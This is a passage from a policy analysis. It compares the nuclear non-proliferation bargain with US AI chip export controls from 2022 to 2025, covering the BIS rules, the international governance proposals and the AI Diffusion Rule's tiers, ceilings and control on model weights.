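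Miller argues that nuclear power programmes make bombs easier to build but have not produced more of them because they also expose governments to pressure. A power programme involves foreign contractors, visible sites and inspectors, so other countries watch it. In 60 declassified US intelligence assessments of weapons programmes, analysts underestimated 15% of the programmes in countries that also had nuclear energy and 52% of those in countries without it. They were not much more accurate about the countries with nuclear energy, because they tended to exaggerate those programmes instead. Officials choose what to declassify, so the sample may be skewed. The United States also had sanctions on countries with energy programmes in 29% of the years in which they pursued weapons, compared with 9% for countries without them.

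Iraq illustrates the opposite case. In 1983 the CIA identified no weapons programme there and thought Iraq's ability to build a bomb by the 1990s would depend critically on a foreign supplier providing a large reactor, preferably a power reactor. Iraq instead turned secretly to uranium enrichment.

The second source of pressure is dependence on imports. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Taiwan and South Korea began building nuclear power stations shortly after starting weapons programmes, and both abandoned those weapons programmes in the late 1970s. At a meeting in 1977, most of the Taiwanese officials present said Taiwan had to accept American demands because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Sweden had planned to produce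 plutonium for bombs in its civil reactors, but it came to rely on American heavy water and then on American enriched uranium, which gave the United States a way to dissuade it from building weapons. All three countries were friendly to the United States and had other reasons to comply, so Miller treats them as easy cases for his theory.

The pressure failed in South Africa, India and Pakistan, which used energy programmes to justify the plants that made their bomb material. The United States waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when it put other interests first. South Africa's leaders expected sanctions to continue because of apartheid, whatever they did about the bomb.

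If Miller is right, civil supply restrained weapons programmes because the supplier could cut off the supply. An unconditional fuel guarantee would weaken that restraint, but a guarantee that ended if the recipient was found in breach would keep most of it. Miller also advises the United States not to insist that its customers renounce enrichment, because they can buy from Russia without making that promise and it would lose its leverage over them.

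### What compliant states were refused

The other half of the bargain, peaceful access, is harder to measure. The usual evidence that controls did little harm is the growth recorded by Goodman, a retired US State Department official. Nuclear power spread from six countries in 1968 to more than 30, and IAEA assistance rose from $2.5 million to $156 million in 2024. After adjusting for prices, population and membership, assistance grew by 50%, or only 0.7% a year. The 2024 total is less than $1 million for each of the IAEA's roughly 180 members, which can help equip a cancer clinic but would cover very little of the cost of a power station.

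NPT members did get something from the treaty's promise, since donors gave extra money to their projects as a benefit of joining. Suppliers rarely tried to deny a country nuclear power stations altogether. Miller found two attempts, against Libya and Iran, and by his account both countries had already started weapons programmes. Only the attempt against Libya succeeded. Some of the 24 countries that had signed power agreements but built nothing by 2003 were just late. Bangladesh, for example, is now building reactors at Rooppur.

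Developing states complain mostly about the suppliers' controls on dual-use equipment and on enrichment and reprocessing. They do not object to every export control, and Goodman says most of them recognise that the suppliers' guidelines support the treaty's aims. Their objections to sanctions are usually more about economic and humanitarian damage than lost nuclear co-operation. The effect of the controls was still being discussed in April 2025, when Giovanna Maletta, Mark Bromley and Kolja Brockmann published a paper on export controls and peaceful uses for the EU Nonproliferation Consortium.

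Goodman's point that there is little evidence of harm is a weak defence because suppliers hold most of the evidence. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell one another about the dual-use exports they refuse, but the group does not publish these notices. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what share of applications from compliant states were refused, how long the rest took, or whether hospitals and universities fared better than fuel-cycle laboratories. Even a full list of refusals would leave out buyers who never applied because they expected to be refused, and sales that one government persuaded another not to make.

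Several of the best-documented refusals were of that last kind. In the 1970s the United States opposed proposed sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. According to Miller, it either stopped each sale, at least partly, or obtained stricter safeguards. All the buyers gave civil reasons. South Korea and Taiwan had weapons programmes, so the suspicion of them was justified. Iran is the strongest example for the developing states' complaint, because it was a member of the NPT and Miller dates its weapons programme to its war with Iraq in the 1980s, after the American objections.

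These refusals fell mainly on enrichment and reprocessing plants, where the evidence of danger is also strongest. Both the nuclear physics and Kroenig's results support treating those plants differently from reactors, hospital equipment and fuel. Studies of ordinary civil help disagree about whether signed agreements spread weapons, but they find no reliable effect from power stations. That is a reasonable basis for supplying power stations widely under inspection. The case for refusing enrichment and reprocessing plants to every newcomer is weaker. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries developed such plants without acquiring nuclear weapons, although he says five of them (Germany, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Sweden) might have gone further without American pressure. Most countries did not use these plants as a step to a bomb, but having one left them closer to building a bomb if their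 intentions changed.

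## First AI chip controls and proposals modelled on nuclear treaties, 2022–2025

### October 2022: one country, two measurements

On 7 October 2022 BIS announced that sellers would need a licence to ship the most powerful AI chips to China, and that it would normally refuse one. This presumption of denial applied equally to Chinese hospitals and weapons laboratories.

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified its controls by stating that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its own citizens. BIS restricted exports by item and country, rather than restricting only those uses, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civil and defence industry, made it hard for an American seller to know where a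 chip would end up.

A chip needed a licence if its speed score, calculated much like the later TPP, was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition made sense because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, which constantly pass results to one another, so poor links slow down the whole cluster.

The rule also restricted chip-making equipment and the help that Americans could give to advanced Chinese chip factories. BIS wrote that China's ability to make such chips itself would be contrary to US national security. Nuclear suppliers are similarly reluctant to export enrichment plants, but since 2011 they have published conditions that a buyer can try to meet. BIS did not name anything a Chinese buyer could do to qualify for the chips. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, described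 the aim as keeping "as large a lead as possible", which a buyer cannot satisfy through good behaviour.

It is uncertain how much of the loss fell on China's armed forces. One commenter on the rule told BIS that Chinese military systems mostly use older chips made in China. BIS conceded that some weapons may not need the newest chips, but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons do.

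### October 2023: density, and some 40 more countries

The condition on data links was easy to avoid. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a speed score of about 4,990 and links of 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but needed no licence because its links ran at 400 gigabytes a second. In its revised rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) acknowledged that chips the 2022 rule did not cover could train AI models nearly as well as those it did.

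The new rule dropped the condition on links and replaced the speed score with TPP. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence however slow its links were, so the rule covered the A800. BIS also added the performance-density test to stop buyers from getting the same total performance from many smaller chips.

A chip with 4,800 TPP on 800 square millimetres has a density of 6. If a designer cuts it into three, each piece has 1,600 TPP on about 267 square millimetres. That is far below 4,800 TPP, but the density is still 6, so each piece still needs a licence. Four pieces of 1,200 TPP would not need a licence, but the designer would have more chips to connect.

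BIS also created a middle class of weaker chips, which sellers could ship to China after giving notice:

| Type of chip | To China and other countries under a US arms embargo | To the other listed countries |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chip with at least 4,800 TPP, or at least 1,600 TPP and a density of 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused | Licence, normally granted |
| Data-centre chip with 2,400–4,800 TPP and a density of 1.6–5.92, or 1,600–4,800 TPP and a density of 3.2–5.92 | Seller notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object | No licence or notice |
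| Gaming or other non-data-centre chip with at least 4,800 TPP | Seller notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object | No licence or notice |
| Gaming or other non-data-centre chip below 4,800 TPP | Not covered | Not covered |

The 2022 rule had concerned China, but BIS had since learned that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad. It extended the licence requirement to the "other listed countries", a group of some 40 that included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. Renting chips remained legal, though BIS asked cloud companies to comment on possible identity checks for their customers.

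BIS chose the countries from lists it already kept for national security concerns, missile technology and arms embargoes, and left out close partners. Those lists were a poor guide to smuggling routes. They did not lead to a licence requirement for any of the five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, that BIS singled out over diversion in November 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promised a "presumption of approval" for most of the added countries. This was considerably more favourable than its treatment of China, but a Saudi university still had to wait for an American decision and had no claim if refused. Outsiders could not check how the presumption worked in practice. One commenter asked BIS to include pending, refused, returned and conditional applications in any licensing data it published. BIS replied that the law requires it to withhold such information unless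 release is in the national interest. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also keeps its refusals private.

Commenters also asked for more warning of new controls. BIS said that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave countries outside it three years' grace in which to join, but there was no equivalent agreement on chips for China or Saudi Arabia to join.

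Some states under the new licence requirement looked for other suppliers. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) reports that Saudi Arabia expanded its joint ventures with the Chinese companies Alibaba and SenseTime and invested $400 million in Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer. Winter-Levy interviewed dozens of officials, executives and analysts and found American opinion split between keeping the technology within a small group of allies, spreading it as fast as possible, and using it to bargain for concessions. Some supporters of bargaining wanted other governments to adopt AI safety standards, and several researchers worked out what such an exchange might look like.

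### Certifying states, as aviation does

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), written by a group at Oxford, Microsoft and other institutions, was the most detailed of the early plans. It proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states that had adopted agreed minimum rules for AI and could enforce them on their own companies.

The idea came mainly from aviation, shipping and finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but the US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country falls short of ICAO standards. This gives governments a strong reason to comply.

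Any state could join by passing the audit, though Trager and colleagues accept that a small group may have to start. They suggest that a certified state should license three things:

- the development and release of any model whose training takes more than, for example, 10^24 operations;
- companies that use more than a set amount of computing power for training;
- data centres with more than, for example, 1,000 data-centre chips, which could not serve unlicensed developers and would have to report the chips they bought and any customer training a large model.

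Under the example figures, a data centre just large enough to need a licence could within weeks train a model that also needs one. A thousand H100s perform about 9.9 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second at peak, so they would reach 10^24 operations in about 12 days, or in a month at 40% of peak. The data centre would also have 15.8 million TPP, about a third above the 12 million limit that BIS chose for rented computing power three years later.

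Members would enforce the scheme by banning imports of goods made using AI from uncertified countries and refusing to export AI chips to those countries. In the strictest version, a country must adopt both bans to be certified. Governments normally hope that others will bear the cost of punishing a violator, but under this scheme every member's law would already require the punishment, and avoiding it would take political effort. The weakness is that if one or two large markets left, others might follow, and the remaining members would have little trade to withhold.

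In support, Trager and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties enforced through trade or finance are the most likely to achieve their aims. But governments may agree to such enforcement mainly where they already want the same result. The import ban would also be much harder to apply than a ban on airlines, because a plane has to land at an airport, while a customs officer can't tell by inspecting a car whether its designers used an AI model from an uncertified country. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

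In return, a member would get access to the other members' markets. Small states could ask the organization's staff to monitor their AI companies, which would save them the cost of building an agency. The organization, or a sister body, would also share safe AI technology. This is more than the 2023 chip rule offered, and an independent body would decide who had complied. But according to a footnote, certification would likely be "a necessary, but not a sufficient" condition for exports of AI supply-chain technology. A certified state could still be refused chips, much as an NPT member can follow every rule and be refused an enrichment plant.

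The plan by Trager and colleagues covers only civilian AI. A state could build military AI and remain certified, whereas the NPT requires non-nuclear states to give up nuclear weapons in exchange for the right to civilian nuclear technology. They chose the narrower scope because they expected military limits to take much longer to negotiate. They also wanted national regulators to deal with the companies, so that foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to steal secrets from the leading laboratories.

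### Chips for Peace and NPT+

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), first published by Lawfare, makes benefit sharing one of three central commitments for a group of countries centred on the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI and share the benefits of safe systems broadly. The third commitment, non-proliferation, is to stop non-members from undercutting the first two, using tools such as export controls on AI hardware and cloud computing. In an interview with Lawfare, O'Keefe called the plan an adaptation of the Atoms for Peace bargain.

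Members would share the benefits especially with states that would not receive them by default. That addresses a failing of the nuclear bargain, in which the right to civil technology was worth most to countries that already had engineers and money. But a commitment to share "broadly" faces the same difficulty as Mexico's proposed "duty to contribute", which failed in the NPT talks because suppliers would not accept an open-ended obligation. Unless the members agree on what they will deliver and to whom, they could honour the commitment with a few subsidised accounts on hosted models, which they could close at any time. The choice of founders also matters, because a government outside the American alliance system would depend on that system's members for both the rules and the benefits.

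In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, a paper hosted by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared how governments have handled powerful technologies. They concluded that only one multilateral arrangement for technologies with military uses has a strong historical precedent. They call it "NPT+", meaning non-proliferation combined with norms of use. As in the nuclear treaty, states that have the technology would keep it and agree not to spread it, and states without it would agree not to acquire it. All states would also accept limits on its use.

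The "plus" stands for those norms. The definition includes no promise of civil supply like the one in Article IV of the NPT. A state without advanced AI would instead gain some assurance that its neighbours won't get the technology and that those who have it will use it with restraint. Article II gave non-nuclear states that kind of assurance in 1968, and many thought it was not enough.

Emery-Xu and colleagues do not claim that NPT+ would work as well for AI as it did for nuclear weapons. They also consider two alternatives, verified limits on developing AI and an international monopoly. For verified limits, they found no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. A monopoly, which recalls the Baruch Plan of 1946, would need less intrusive monitoring because there would be fewer national projects to watch, but it might erode national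 sovereignty. They think it is too early to say which of these options is feasible.

### The case against the nuclear model

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both cited the IAEA as an example for AI governance. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, think the comparison leads governments towards controls that will fail. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere, and they see no equivalent in AI to plutonium or enriched uranium.

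They first argue that AI is used more widely than nuclear technology. Nuclear power provides less than 10% of the world's energy, and the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb. AI has uses in nearly every industry, and most of its military uses, such as planning, intelligence and maintenance, do not involve weapons. AI might help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, but so might a physics doctorate, which governments do not license.

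Control is harder still because knowledge and software can be copied and spread almost for free. If open-weight models follow closely behind the best closed-weight ones, they will be good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, and withholding the best chips will achieve little. Control is also harder because private companies lead in AI and make money by distributing their models as widely as possible, whereas the US government could keep its early fissile material locked up.

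Finally, a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes its position in the world, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This is also a problem for inspection, although Horowitz and Kahn do not emphasize it. An IAEA inspector looks for a fixed amount of material, such as 8 kg of plutonium, which is as dangerous now as it was in 1968. There is no equivalent amount of computing power above which a model becomes dangerous, and any threshold that regulators choose will go out of date. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold of 10^24 operations would need adjusting as algorithms become more efficient.

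Horowitz and Kahn would rely on existing regulators and standards bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Trager and colleagues also based their plan on ICAO, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Both want common standards, but they disagree on whether refusing chips to outsiders would help enforce them.

The argument is weaker on nuclear history. Horowitz and Kahn say that nuclear technology depends on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials, but many countries have uranium ore. Suppliers held back the technology for enriching uranium and separating plutonium, and A. Q. Khan's sales showed that this technology could spread too. Controls still slowed the spread of the bomb, because anyone who bought the designs had to build and run thousands of machines. Using a stolen weights file takes no comparable effort, so the objection about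 copying is much stronger for weights than for chips.

### Chips as fissile material

Defenders of the comparison base their argument on chips. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, and Scharre (2024), in *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think*, argues that governments can control who gets the specialised chips needed to train the most advanced models. Weights can be copied only after someone has trained them, and training the best ones takes a great many chips. Horowitz and Kahn themselves observe that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. For now, a few governments acting together can therefore decide who trains models at the largest scale.

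As evidence that chips matter most, Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its score on standard tests, a relationship they say has held over fifteen orders of magnitude. This is good evidence that a developer with a million times more computing power will do better, but weaker evidence that a rival with a tenth as much will fall behind. A method that cuts the computing needed by a factor of ten would barely change a correlation measured over so wide a range, yet it would let that rival catch up.

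Chips are also physical objects that officials could count. Hendrycks and colleagues propose licences that record each chip, its recipient and any planned resale, with exemptions for buyers that have a strong compliance record and report every transfer. The exemptions would reward companies, but not states, for good behaviour. But nobody was keeping such a count when they wrote. Nuclear accounting starts from a declared opening stock, and no government had one for the chips already sold. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that chip controls are hard to target well and that exporters and US officials lacked reliable ways to oversee them. Horowitz and Kahn point to reports of large-scale smuggling to China. Researchers have since designed ways to track or disable chips remotely, but in 2025 accounting for chips like safeguarded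 uranium was still more a goal than a practice.

Even a perfect count would serve a narrower purpose than the American rules, because Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states. They consider it implausible that companies could protect their weights against a superpower. Published weights need a separate agreement, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist.

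The scarcity is also temporary, and the United States does not control it alone. CNAS (2023) attributes Washington's success with South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s to its dominance of the civil nuclear industry, and warns that chip controls need the co-operation of allies because the supply chain runs through several countries. Winter-Levy found that in late 2024 China could not make enough advanced chips for itself, let alone for export, but he said the American advantage depended on current circumstances. While that advantage lasts, chips can partly fill the role of fissile material, because other governments want them enough to accept conditions on their supply. A promise of supply would matter much less to those governments once they could buy comparable chips from China.

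## The AI Diffusion Rule, January–May 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule used the American lead in chips to set terms for the whole world, and it is still the most complete attempt at tiered access to AI. It allowed every country outside the embargoed group either unlimited chips or a published quantity, with a list of conditions for getting more.

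Before the rule, the U.S. government negotiated large chip sales to the Gulf one at a time. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) describes the best-known case, in which the Emirati company G42 divested from Chinese firms, removed its Huawei technology and partnered with Microsoft in return for Nvidia chips. The talks took months and frustrated most of the people involved, so officials wanted standard terms that a company would have to meet only once.

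### Three groups of countries

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the regulations, which required a licence to send the 2023 rule's most strictly controlled chips anywhere in the world but relaxed that requirement for some destinations.

The first group was 18 close partners. Twelve were European: Britain, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Under a licence exception, a company based in one of these countries or the United States could receive unlimited chips at sites within the group if it signed a one-time certificate promising not to pass them to prohibited users. The seller had to send that certificate to BIS only for buyers receiving 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

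The most restricted group was the states under a US arms embargo and Macau. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* counts 25 such destinations. BIS would normally refuse to license chip exports to them or to their companies abroad, as it already did.

Every other country, including India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Brazil, fell into the middle group. Most of these countries had never needed an American licence for AI chips. The regulations named the 18 partners but set no criteria for other countries to join them.

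### Routes to chips for the middle group

A buyer in the middle group could get chips in several ways, each with its own ceiling:

| Route | Who shared the ceiling | Ceiling in TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | One buyer, including its parent company | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 a year |
| National allocation | All licensed buyers in the country | 790 million for 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
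| Larger national allocation, after an agreement with Washington | All licensed buyers in the country | Up to 1.58 billion for 2025–2027 | Up to 100,000 |
| National validated operator | One company in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal validated operator | One company based in the United States or a partner country | 7% of its computing power in any one country, 25% in the whole middle group | Depends on the company |

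Small orders had the simplest requirements. The buyer certified that it had not exceeded the yearly limit, and the seller sent BIS a copy within 30 days. The seller also had to give advance notice of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. Any number of buyers in a country could do this, and their orders did not count against the national allocation, which covered only licensed chips. Thirty unrelated companies and universities could therefore have used their full allowances to import more chips in one year than the allocation permitted over three years.

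Smugglers could also have exploited this generous allowance. Ten shell companies that hid their common owner could together have imported 17,000 H100s a year. To detect this, BIS would have had little to rely on beyond the companies' own signed statements and whatever their suppliers noticed.

Larger orders needed a licence. BIS would presume approval until the licensed chips in a country reached 790 million TPP, and then refuse further applications. A licence generally lasted one year, and the application had to include a purchase order, so a buyer could not reserve part of the allocation without a deal. The allocation did not guarantee delivery, since no company had to sell and BIS could still refuse an application below the ceiling. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes a public dashboard showing how much of its allocation each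 country had used, which was more than outsiders could learn about licensing under the 2023 rule.

A government could as much as double its country's allocation by giving the United States assurances. The regulations did not say what those assurances had to contain, and the list of countries that had given them was empty when the rule appeared.

### Validated data-centre operators

Data-centre operators that BIS had vetted in advance had the highest ceilings. An approved operator no longer needed a licence for each purchase, and its chips did not count against the national allocation.

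Any company from outside the embargoed group could apply for national status, which covered one country at a time. An operator's ceiling under this status began at 40,000 H100-equivalents. It rose by 20,000 a quarter until early 2026 and then by 50,000 a quarter, reaching 320,000 in 2027. The ceiling applied to the total number of chips in place, so an operator that had reached it could add only the quarterly increase, plus replacements for chips that had broken or been moved out.

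Universal status let an operator build in most of the world under a single authorisation, but only companies based in the United States or one of the 18 partner countries could apply. An operator could place at most 25% of its computing power in the middle group and 7% in any one of its countries. For an operator with chips equal to a million H100s, those limits were 250,000 and 70,000, so it would have needed at least four countries to use its full allowance. American operators also had to keep at least half their computing power in the United States, so their data centres in partner countries such as Britain and Japan would have had to share the other half with those in middle-group countries such as Brazil.

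In return for these ceilings, operators accepted detailed duties:

- An accredited outside assessor had to certify every year that the data centre met the US government's security standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud data (FedRAMP High).
- Server rooms could have no windows, and the site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
- Nobody with a work history in the Chinese government or military could enter unescorted, and people who had worked for Chinese companies needed extra vetting.
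- The operator had to remove Chinese-made advanced chips and networking equipment from its supply chain.
- It had to review every interface through which someone could reach controlled weights and limit how fast data came out. If the permitted rate would allow extraction of the weights within six months, only a narrow, well-defined interface could remain open.

Operators also had to account twice a year for the chips at each site, covering purchases, transfers, installations, losses, breakages and resales. Nuclear operators account for uranium in much the same way, but their accounts go to an international agency, while the chip accounts would have gone to BIS, which could also inspect the records on site. An applicant for national status had to explain how it would show that its chips were still in the authorised country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the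 chips and secure servers nearby.

The conditions treated using advanced AI differently from making it. Without BIS's permission, a validated operator could not train a model above the weights threshold in a middle-group country, or for a company based in one. It could fine-tune such a model with up to a quarter of the operations used in the original training, and it could run finished models for customers without restriction. In his 2004 offer, President Bush had made a similar distinction between running reactors and enriching their fuel.

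BIS could revoke an operator's status for breaking the conditions. A company that met the conditions could also lose national status, because that status depended on an arrangement between its government and the United States that either government could cancel. The regulations were unclear on whether every national operator needed such an arrangement. One passage required the arrangement for operators from the middle group, while another said only that BIS "may" seek assurances from the host government.

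### Poland

Poland joined NATO in 1999 and the European Union in 2004, and it belongs to both the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group. Under the 2023 chip rule, buyers in Poland needed no licence. The Diffusion Rule put Poland in the middle group, along with 18 other NATO members. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members, including Portugal but not Spain, were outside the first group.

Little would have changed for a Polish university. Once it signed a form, it could have bought 1,700 H100s a year. Running at 40% of peak speed, that many chips could perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for its largest class of models, in just under six months. A company that wanted 10,000 would have needed a licence, and its chips would have counted against the 50,000 available to Poland through 2027. A German company with no validated status would have drawn on the same allocation if it built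 a data centre in Poland, because BIS counted licensed chips against the host country's allocation.

A Polish data-centre company with larger plans could have applied for national status, provided that the Polish and US governments had reached an arrangement, and installed up to 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It could not have applied for universal status, under which its German competitors could seek a single authorisation covering most of the world, so it would have needed a separate authorisation for each country. Nor could it have used the exception for close partners to supply a data centre in Germany, because that exception depended on where the company was headquartered as well as where the data centre was.

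The division also split the EU's single market. Goods move between Berlin and Warsaw without customs checks, but a company shipping more than a small order of controlled chips between the two cities would have needed American authorisation.

American cloud companies with universal status could have built data centers in Poland without using up its chip allocation. Poland would then have had a great deal of computing power on its territory, but those companies would have controlled it. The ceilings were highest for this kind of access and lowest for chips that a Polish buyer could own without meeting the validated-operator conditions.

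Every nuclear, chemical and biological regime treats Poland as compliant, and its place in the middle group was not based on a finding of breach. Poland could have negotiated for a larger allocation, but the regulations provided no action or agreement that would move it into the first group.

### The control on model weights

The rule also created the first export control on model weights, under a new US control list entry, ECCN 4E091. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold used training compute as a proxy for capability because BIS could not test every model before its owner transferred the weights.

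Sending such weights to any country required a licence. Companies based in the United States or the 18 partner countries could use an exception, and could store the weights in a middle-group country if the building met the security conditions. BIS would normally refuse a licence for companies based anywhere else. An American developer could therefore have run its best model on its own servers in Warsaw and sold its answers to Polish banks, but it could not normally have sold them the weights.

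The control also covered weights made outside the United States. A French developer that trained a model above the threshold in Paris on Nvidia chips would have needed a US licence to give the weights to a Polish company. US export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export. BIS exempted permanent employees of companies based in the first group, so a Polish engineer at an American laboratory could continue to work on its models.

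According to Carnegie, no closed-weight model met the threshold when the rule appeared, so the control applied only to future models. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under half the 10^26 threshold, and the model's weights were public in any case.

Published weights were exempt for models of any size. US export law does not control technology that anyone can obtain freely, and BIS judged that the benefits of open-weight models "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The effective threshold for closed-weight models could also rise above 10^26 operations, because a model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model. The reasoning was that restricting a model's weights achieves little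 if equally good ones are free to download. But the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls as training methods improve, so developers and BIS could have disagreed about what the threshold was. BIS offered to settle individual cases on request.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that these exemptions made the control largely symbolic. The control would still have kept closed weights in secure buildings, which matters if the main danger is theft. But it left a large gap in limiting who holds powerful models, because a developer needed a licence to share its weights with one Polish hospital and could publish them to everyone, including the Chinese army, without one.

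### The government's reasons

BIS cited US intelligence assessments that advanced models could serve armies and spies, support cyberattacks, enable government mass surveillance, and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. The preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), gives the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that supplies protocols and helps a novice troubleshoot failed experiments. It also acknowledges that AI could improve access to healthcare, education and food if "validated entities operating under secure conditions" hold it.

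Officials also still worried about Chinese companies using data centres abroad. According to Carnegie, they hoped to have American cloud companies and trusted local firms control access to them.

The government also had an industrial aim. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential not to "offshore" AI and to have the world's AI run "on American rails". This aim explains parts of the rule that concern about misuse cannot. An American cloud company's data centre in Britain posed no obvious risk of diversion, yet it counted towards the limit of half its computing power that the company could keep abroad. Nuclear suppliers had commercial motives too, but the NPT at least stated its conditions in terms of weapons. A middle-group country that satisfied every security concern would still have faced ceilings designed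 to keep most computing power elsewhere.

### Objections and replies

Nvidia and Oracle, which both stood to lose sales, lobbied hard against the rule. Oracle called it "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". The companies' more serious argument was that ceilings and paperwork would push the middle group towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei and Alibaba, leaving the United States with less business and influence.

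The administration replied that China had few chips to offer. It saw no evidence that Chinese companies could export large numbers of AI chips soon. Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its own advanced chips, and China was smuggling in Western chips to meet its own needs. This was a strong answer for 2025 but a weaker one for the three years the allocations covered, and Carnegie accepted that American leverage might decline as Chinese production grew.

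Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, raised a different objection at a Senate hearing in May, saying the rule had signalled to some 120 countries that the United States might not supply the AI they needed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. China's current shortage does not remove that concern, because a government planning a data centre has to consider who will supply the next generation of chips. The regulations gave allocations only to 2027, and BIS declined to set later ones, saying that technology and security needs were changing too fast. India's experience at Tarapur had shown other governments the risk of depending on a supplier that can revise its terms.

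The excluded allies objected to their status as well as to the limits on supply. The European Commission wanted every EU country to be able to buy advanced chips without limits. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the EU was "an economic opportunity for the U.S., not a security risk". Carnegie warned that countries in the middle group, which included India as well as the NATO members, might see the security conditions as an attempt to impose American values and protect American companies.

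Administrative concerns only partly justify the division. Chips sold freely to Poland could be resold, and a short list of partners is easier to monitor than a long one. But this argument applies equally to several of the 18 partners, and BIS could have addressed the risk in other ways, such as requiring buyers in allied countries to report their chips.

The rule had supporters outside the administration. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, praised the approach in the *Wall Street Journal*. The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party urged the administration to go ahead. Carnegie thought much of the concept sound but warned that its complexity could cause long licensing delays unless BIS administered the rule competently.

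### Would the ceilings have been high enough?

Defenders of the rule could say that most countries would never have reached their limits. Carnegie thought the rule would have little effect on most countries, because only a few had the ambition and the means to build major AI data centres, but it gave no figures for demand. The amount of work the permitted chips could have done can be tested.

At 40% of their peak speed, 50,000 H100s perform 10^26 operations in about two months. One country's allocation therefore provided enough computing power to train a model at the weights threshold, which no closed-weight model had reached. It would have more than met the needs of a country that wanted chips for universities, hospitals and ministries, especially as each institution could import a small order outside the allocation.

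The ceiling looks tighter when compared with the plans of governments that wanted to compete in AI. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would support "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 of the latest AI chips each. A single gigafactory in Poland would have exceeded even the doubled allocation, because the ceiling was measured in TPP and the latest chips were faster than the H100, so it would have needed a validated operator. Carnegie also mentions south-east Asian governments that were investing heavily in data centres full of Nvidia chips, and growing interest in American AI technology among the Gulf states.

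Giving every country the same cap also produced very different allocations per person. Poland, India and Luxembourg were each allowed 50,000 H100s, which comes to roughly 1,350 per million people in Poland and about 35 per million in India. Most countries would plausibly have stayed below their ceilings until 2027, but that claim is much less secure if countries are weighted by population, because India alone has about a sixth of the world's people and wanted a large AI industry.

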